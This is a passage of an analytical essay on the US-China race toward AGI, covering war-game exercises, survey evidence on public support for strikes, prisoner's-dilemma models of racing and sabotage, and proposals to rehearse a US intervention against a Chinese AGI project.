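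Participants also don't face the consequences of their decisions. They advise a president who never responds, they have no voters or army, and the game ends after two hours. This could make them bolder than real advisers, because no one will die, or more cautious, because colleagues are watching and RAND is taking notes. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

More senior players would help with some of these problems. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a cyber exercise with members of two House committees, one of them focused on competition with China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of them played Washington, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Members of Congress know what voters will tolerate. But an agent trained on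 past hacking can hardly show whether Xi would risk a war over superintelligence, because none of its training material involved that choice.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. If their successors feel the same, they may also be reluctant to start a conflict that could turn nuclear.

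But leaders don't always act on the results of war games. In September 1964, senior officials including McGeorge Bundy and General Curtis LeMay took part in a Pentagon game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up. President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign the following March, and it failed in much the same way.

### Would voters support a strike?

A president thinking about a strike would also consider public opinion, and surveys about nuclear programmes give a rough idea of what might affect it. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States about attacking a country that was about to build its first nuclear bomb, and randomly varied how they described the country. Support for a strike was 11 to 13 percentage points lower when the country was described as a democracy.

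Americans might therefore be more willing to attack a project in China than a similar one in a democracy. However, the country in the survey had no nuclear weapons yet, so respondents didn't have to consider losing an American city in retaliation. They also already understood the danger of a nuclear bomb, whereas a president would have to explain to them why a Chinese AI system was equally dangerous.

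### A race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, so both act selfishly and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when a race between two countries would take this form.

In their model, each country chooses between careful and accelerated development without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one of them gets AGI. Let *W* be what AGI is worth to the winner and *R* what it is worth to the runner-up. If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance is *x*, which is below 50%. Acceleration by either country also makes AGI more dangerous, which costs both of them *D*. Accelerating against a careful rival pays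 if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*W* − *R*) > *D*

Suppose *W* is 100, *R* is 20, *x* is 30% and *D* is 10. The left side is then 16, which is more than 10, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful development | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerated development | 66 | 50 |

Accelerating is better in both columns. So both countries accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 by being careful.

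If *D* is 20 instead, accelerating against a careful rival yields only 56, so a country that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, since that yields 40 rather than 24. Both outcomes are stable, so to reach the better one, the countries must convince each other that they will be careful. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

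They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and development earns some income until then. With *D* back at 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating against a careful rival in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development is stable as long as it earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more per round. An agreement that works while AGI looks distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant within each race, but acknowledge that it might change as technology advances.

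### How much the payoffs decide

These results depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. The model assumes that one reckless country is enough to cause the full danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limits. Under that assumption, once the rival has accelerated, being careful makes nobody safer. If a second reckless country instead added another 20 to the harm, then with the numbers in the table, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 30 from accelerating and 34 from staying careful. The stable outcome would then be for one country to race and the other to hold back, which isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

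For a leader considering war, the model's most important assumption is that *R* is positive, meaning that the country that loses the race still gains from AGI because the technology spreads. Sceptics of a decisive lead hold roughly this view, and it excludes the fear of conquest on which MAIM depends. Neither country can attack in the model, either.

The model's results would be very different with both changes. Suppose a country is so far behind that it has only a 30% chance of winning even if it accelerates. Suppose also that an attack would certainly end the race and leave both countries without AGI, with losses to the attacker valued at 20. If *R* is 20, staying in the race is worth 34 and attacking is worth −20, so racing is the better choice. If *R* is −100, because the winner would dominate the loser, staying in the race is worth −50 and attacking is the better choice. The result depends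 on how bad the leader thinks coming second would be, which has to be judged outside the model.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries view the benefits and dangers the same way, but Washington and Beijing may not. A threat can fail because one government misjudges how frightened the other is, and that mistake can't occur in a model where both know the same payoffs.

Sabotage is one of the choices in Root's model. In its simplest version, also a prisoner's dilemma, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In this game both sides carry out sabotage, whereas MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of it will make both hold back.

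That result should worry MAIM's supporters only if the payoffs are realistic. A prisoner's dilemma is defined as a game in which the selfish choice is better whatever the other side does. Treating sabotage as the selfish choice therefore assumes that its benefits exceed its risks. If a government thought sabotage had a fair chance of leading to nuclear war, its payoffs would be different and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

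### Rehearsing an intervention

Participants in the RAND exercises described above were never asked directly whether to attack China's AGI project. In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Stokes recommended an exercise that would ask them this, to find out when and how Washington might act against such a project. He wants officials to consider diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks as well as military strikes. He worries that a surprise breakthrough could bring China close to AGI first.

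Agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency would have to work out what intelligence would justify a strike, decide which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and consider whether strikes could lead to a general war. At an online event the following week, Stokes compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn how nuclear weapons worked before they could decide what to do about them.

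William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, warned that striking Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it would be extremely reckless to bomb them over what China might later do with them. Mazarr proposes that governments rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

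Hartung's criticism is a strong argument against a strike but a weaker one against an exercise. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied how to attack China's nuclear programme. They found that an attack would be riskier and less effective than John F. Kennedy had hoped, and the United States didn't attack. An exercise on AGI might similarly show that nobody knows which buildings matter or whether copies of the model exist elsewhere.

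But planning also has risks. A president who would never have asked for a plan may inherit one, as Johnson did from Kennedy. Chinese officials might also treat news of a government exercise as evidence that Washington had decided to attack.

The aftermath of the first strike would probably be the most useful part to rehearse. RAND's format already includes a second turn. In an exercise on attacking China, participants could return to learn that the strike had destroyed the main data centre, but that Chinese engineers had restarted the model elsewhere and Chinese leaders were choosing targets in the United States.
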